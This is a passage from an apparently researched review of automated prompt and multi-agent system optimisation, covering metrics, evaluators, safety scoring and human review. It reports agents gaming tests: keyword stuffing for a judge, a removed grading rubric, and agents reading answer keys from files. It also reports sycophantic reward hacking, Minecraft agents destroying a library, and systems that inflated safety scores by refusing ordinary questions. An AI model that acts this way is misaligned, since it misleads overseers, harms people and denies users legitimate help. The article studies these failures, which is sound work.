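| GPTSwarm | 47.9 | 45.2 | 47.9 |
| AFlow | 51.3 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| MaAS | 51.8 | 51.0 | 50.3 |

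GPTSwarm scored the same on competition maths whether it was trained on Python functions or on competition maths. Its training on MATH seems to have taught it nothing specific to the task, which is consistent with its tie with voting. AFlow loses 4.1 points when it moves from code to maths, so its search learns something specific to the task that doesn't transfer. MaAS loses least, perhaps because it chooses operators afresh for each question.

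In the other direction, from MATH to the easier GSM8K, all three scored 0.5 to 0.8 points higher than after training on GSM8K itself. Hard problems may make better training data because they produce more failures for the optimiser to learn from. But the standard error on GSM8K is about one point, so the difference may also be due to chance.

Training on several tasks at once consistently hurt methods that produce a single design. Zhang and colleagues mixed the MATH and MBPP training sets for DyLAN, GPTSwarm and AFlow, each with two base models. All twelve scores were 1.1 to 6.2 points lower than after separate training. Some teams scored below their own base model. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5 alone gets 41.2% on MATH, but it got 39.2% with GPTSwarm trained on the mixture. EvoFlow, which keeps a population of 15 workflows and picks among them for each query, lost 0.2 points on MATH and gained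 0.7 on MBPP.

A company with several kinds of query therefore needs either a separate search for each, which multiplies the design cost, or a method that picks a design per query. For maths queries, it might need one search for word problems and another for geometry, and each would have to recover its own cost.

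## The metric, the evaluator and human review

A search is worth running only if its score measures something the user wants, and none of the methods in the three categories determines what that should be. In EvoPrompt, DSPy and GPTSwarm, a person writes the metric. PromptBreeder rewrites even its own mutation instructions, but Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rewrite its fitness function, which a person supplies.

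Other methods use a language model as the evaluator. DyLAN's ranker picks the best answers in a round, AgentVerse's evaluator compares the result with the goal, and in EvoAgent's selection step the model reads the description of a new expert and decides whether to keep it. People wrote the prompts for these evaluators, and in AgentVerse a person can do the evaluation instead.

ARTEMIS, a commercial platform that tunes whole agents, lets users state the goal in ordinary language. *Evolving Excellence* (Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "maximize accuracy while maintaining reasonable latency". A language model judges the benchmark results against this goal, and unless the user also specifies how to convert results into a score, the trade-off between accuracy and latency is left to the model. In one of the paper's experiments, ARTEMIS cut an agent's token use by 39.1%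 but slightly lowered its accuracy, which is an improvement only if the user cares more about the token savings than the lost accuracy.

### Reasoning in the answer field

DSPy's simplest program for GSM8K makes one call with the signature `question -> answer`, which has no field for reasoning. With GPT-3.5 it solved 24.0% of the development questions before compiling. Adding random questions with bare answers as demonstrations raised this to 33.1%. One round of bootstrapping reached 44.0% and a second reached 64.7%. On the test questions, the score rose from 25.2% before compiling to 61.7% after the second round.

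Khattab and colleagues found the reason when they read the compiled prompts, which let the model work through the problem inside the answer field before giving the number. This passed because the metric extracted only the final number. On the pencil problem, a bare "3" would fail and "14 × 12 = 168, 31 × 5 = 155, so 13 are left" would pass.

Nobody had asked for reasoning, so it must have come from the selection of examples. The uncompiled program probably wrote out its working sometimes, and those runs would have reached the right number more often. Bootstrapping keeps only successful runs, so the demonstrations contained more working than the program's usual output. The model imitated them, and the second round started from a program that already reasoned more.

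This was harmless because the user wanted correct numbers and got more of them. The same behaviour would cause problems if another program copied the answer field into a spreadsheet column that accepts only numbers. It would also be a problem in a lesson for pupils, because the metric would pass faulty working as long as the final number was right.

A developer can prevent this by putting the extra requirement into the metric. The metric in the maths team's DSPy code accepts an answer only if the whole field matches the key, so it would reject a field that included working. Khattab and colleagues describe a question-answering metric that accepts an answer only if it is correct and appears in one of the retrieved passages.

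### Higher scores without better work

Optimisers can also raise a score without improving the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several such cases from months of running prompt optimisers in production on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality.

In one compliance task, an agent had to explain why a contract clause broke the rules, and a language model judge compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

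Another optimiser edited the prompt of a model that graded code from 1 to 5, to bring its grades closer to human ones. It replaced the entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned text with no grades, and the program that read the output silently filled in a 3 for each missing one. Since 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the selection step chose the prompt without the rubric. A person noticed the problem later.

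Wrong labels also damaged the prompt. A bug had marked some contracts as compliant although they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the metric counted this as a mistake, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

The largest false score came from agents that could open files and found the answer key among stored results. They passed all 47 contract cases, while the same prompt without file access passed 68.1%. A badly written test case exposed them because agents could pass it only by cheating. Wahi now plants one such case in each set of tests, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

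Wahi also added mechanical checks that the language-model judge can't overrule. They limit the number of edits, look for instructions to open files and check that the output format hasn't changed. Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, these checks and a rule that reverses any change that lowers the pass rate stopped 13 changes. That count includes the placeholder rubric, but Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it, so the automatic total may be lower.

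Improving the judge itself was harder. Rewriting its rubric four times did not help. Having it write its reasons before its grade raised exact agreement with the reference grades from 42.6% to 51.9%. This was a gain of five repositories out of 54, but only three more than the original judge matched. A tuned model, not a person, had supplied 39 of the 54 reference grades. These findings come from one engineer's field notes, mostly on small test sets, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

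Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tested the problem under controlled conditions. They ran GEPA, the optimiser that rewrites prompts after reading the traces, on three tasks with a deliberate flaw in the reward:

- Half of a set of MMLU questions carried a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
- Simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. For users who trusted AI uncritically, the reward went to agreeing with them.
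- The model had to link words through common phrases and list objections to its own links. The grader could read the objections, so leaving them out could earn a higher score.

GEPA generally raised the flawed reward and lowered the score for the intended behaviour. But the prompts that caused frequent cheating usually described the trick in plain words, and did so more often than the written reasoning of models that had learned the same tasks by reinforcement learning. When a language model deleted the instructions that led to cheating, cheating fell and the score for the intended behaviour rose.

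In most runs, the researchers told the optimiser to look for tricks, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. They also told the editing model which trick to remove. They report that when GEPA ran without the hint, the prompts still revealed more than the written reasoning. All three tricks are simple enough for a model to use without reasoning, and Biddulph and Carroll don't expect the prompts to have the same advantage with complicated ones.

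A fault that the base model already has may also be missing from the optimised prompt. In an early version of the word task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever the prompt, so the optimised prompts did not need to discourage self-criticism.

### Safety as part of the score

An optimiser can make a system safer or less safe even if nobody mentions safety. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (2025) optimised a prompt for helpfulness on requests from malicious users. With one helpfulness score, the optimiser soon added an instruction to refuse harmful requests, perhaps because that score also rewarded safety. Using a different score drastically changed how often attacks succeeded.

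AgentVerse shows the danger of judging only the result. Chen, Su and colleagues had agents work together in Minecraft to make items such as books and bookshelves. Occasionally, instead of gathering materials, an agent harmed other agents or destroyed a village library to take what it needed. The researchers see this as agents pursuing efficiency and consider it a safety concern, but they don't report how often it happened.

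AgentVerse's evaluator compares the state of the game with the goal, so a bookshelf made from a wrecked library would probably pass unless the goal ruled that out. Criticism from the other agents may not help either. In another run, two agents criticised a third for making things the team didn't need, and it returned to the task, but an agent that destroys a library to finish the bookshelf is already on task.

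AgentBreeder therefore scores safety separately. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, search over agent systems written as Python code, as ADAS does:

1. The search starts from seven hand-designed systems, such as a debate and an agent that revises its own work.
2. Each system gets a score on a capability benchmark and another on SaladData, a safety benchmark. For safety, a language model checks the responses against yes-or-no questions based on the principles that Anthropic published for Claude.
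3. The algorithm groups systems with similar code. In each group it keeps those that no other system beats on one score without losing on the other.
4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet modifies one of these systems or combines two, until there are ten new ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

After 20 generations with GPT-4o mini as the base model, Rosser and Foerster chose the system with the highest sum of capability and safety scores for each benchmark, excluding systems that had gamed the safety score. The seven starting systems scored between 18.0% and 40.8% on safety, and between 85.2% and 87.2% on a separate test of helpfulness.

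| Benchmark | Capability, best starting system (%) | Capability, chosen system (%) | Safety, chosen system (%) | Helpfulness, chosen system (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

The average safety gain of 79.4% in the abstract is relative to the safest starting system's 40.8%. In points, the gains were 45.2, 43.6 and 8.4, an average of 32.4. The abstract also states that capability held steady or improved, but on DROP the chosen system scored below all but one of the starting systems. The 21% capability gain reported for GPQA came from a different system, which scored only 57.6% on helpfulness.

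The search also produced systems that scored well on safety by refusing to answer questions. One system reached 95.2% on safety but only 49.6% on helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster found that such systems answered any question outside their field with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The search optimised only capability and safety, so it did not penalise these refusals. The researchers caught the problem because they had added the helpfulness test as a check.

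Rosser and Foerster also ran the search in reverse for ten generations, rewarding capability and unsafe answers. The most unsafe system gave harmful answers 81.6% of the time and scored 67.7% on DROP, about the same as a plain step-by-step agent. They conclude that unsafe designs are easier to find than safe ones, but the evidence is thin because the gain was small and the measurement is unstable. The most unsafe starting system already gave harmful answers 76.8% of the time, and both figures have a margin of error of 4.8 points. Another starting system, which assigns roles to its agents, has a harm score of 46.4% in this experiment, while its safety score in the other experiment implies 82%.

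When they optimised capability alone, safety improved slightly. So these experiments don't show that searching for capable designs makes them unsafe by default.

### Failures that the three categories miss

MAST, Cemri and colleagues' (2025) classification of failures in multi-agent systems, gives a rough idea of which problems the three categories could fix. It covers 14 kinds of failure in 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). The frameworks include AutoGen and ChatDev (*The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). The shares below are the ones Brookes and colleagues cite, and the last column is an inference from the descriptions of the groups.

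| Group of failures | Share | Nearest category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification and design | 41.77% | Prompt optimisation, and partly agent profiling |
| Coordination and communication | 36.94% | Inter-agent communication, and partly prompt optimisation |
| Verification and termination | 21.30% | None |

The shares are approximate. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the same percentages to a sample of just over 200 runs, while *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, gives 32.3% for coordination. The second paper's finer breakdown suggests that prompts matter more than roles in the specification group, since agents ignored the task's instructions in 11.8% of cases and stepped outside their role in only 1.5%.

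Changing the communication graph would fix only some coordination failures, because an agent can receive a message and still not use it. That is why the pencil problem needed a new rule in the summariser's prompt.

Failures in the verification group include agents stopping too early and checkers approving wrong results. Some systems have a verification stage, such as AgentVerse's evaluator or EvoMAC's testing team, but people designed those stages. A search that can add agents might add a checker, but it would keep the checker only if doing so improved the score on the metric, so a person still has to define what counts as finished.

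*The Ineliminable Anchor* draws a similar conclusion. It matches the three groups to three places where people can set standards: the instructions for each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the criteria for accepting the final output.

A score may not show how a system failed. *MASLab* found that 57% of AgentVerse's failures on MATH with the small model Qwen-2.5-14B were outputs in the wrong format. One common cause was the recruiting step, where the model must return a set number of agents in a fixed layout. An accuracy score counts these failures as wrong answers, so someone who reads only the score might try to improve the agents' arithmetic rather than their formatting.

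### What a person can check

Prompts are the easiest thing to review, because a developer can read one before release, delete a line and run the tests again. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove parts of long prompts to see which instructions mattered, and this often shortened the prompts substantially without lowering the reward. DSPy's demonstrations take more careful reading, because reasoning in the answer field appears there only as a pattern in the examples rather than as an instruction.

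People can read a prompt without understanding why it works. PromptBreeder's best first prompt for SVAMP, a set of maths problems, was "visualise solve number". Its best prompts for CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, told the model to solve a "math word problem". That error came from the task description the researchers supplied. A reviewer would have spotted it, but it wasn't apparent from the system's score of 85.4%.

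GPTSwarm's result is harder to interpret. A developer can see that the link from checker to summariser has a probability of 0.9, but can't tell from the number why the link helped or whether it was chance. The final graph is fixed, though, so a person can test it before release. G-Designer chooses a graph with a neural network, so its choice is hard to explain from the weights. Anyone who knows Python can read systems written as code, such as those from ADAS and AgentBreeder, but a search can produce hundreds of them. ARTEMIS makes review easier by showing users each proposed change with its score and ancestry, and it lets them step in during the search.

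Generated roles are short and in plain English, but AgentVerse and EvoAgent write them after the query arrives. A person could approve each team before it starts. This might be worthwhile for a large software project, but it would cancel the benefit of automation for a school maths problem. DyLAN's roles come from a fixed pool, so a developer can read them all in advance.

MaAS and EvoMAS make a design for each query, so nobody sees the complete design before it runs. A person can still review the parts beforehand, such as MaAS's set of operators or EvoMAS's starting pool, and read a sample of the records afterwards. Mechanical checks like Wahi's could also run on every new design before it handles a query, for example to reject any that gives an agent access to files it doesn't need.
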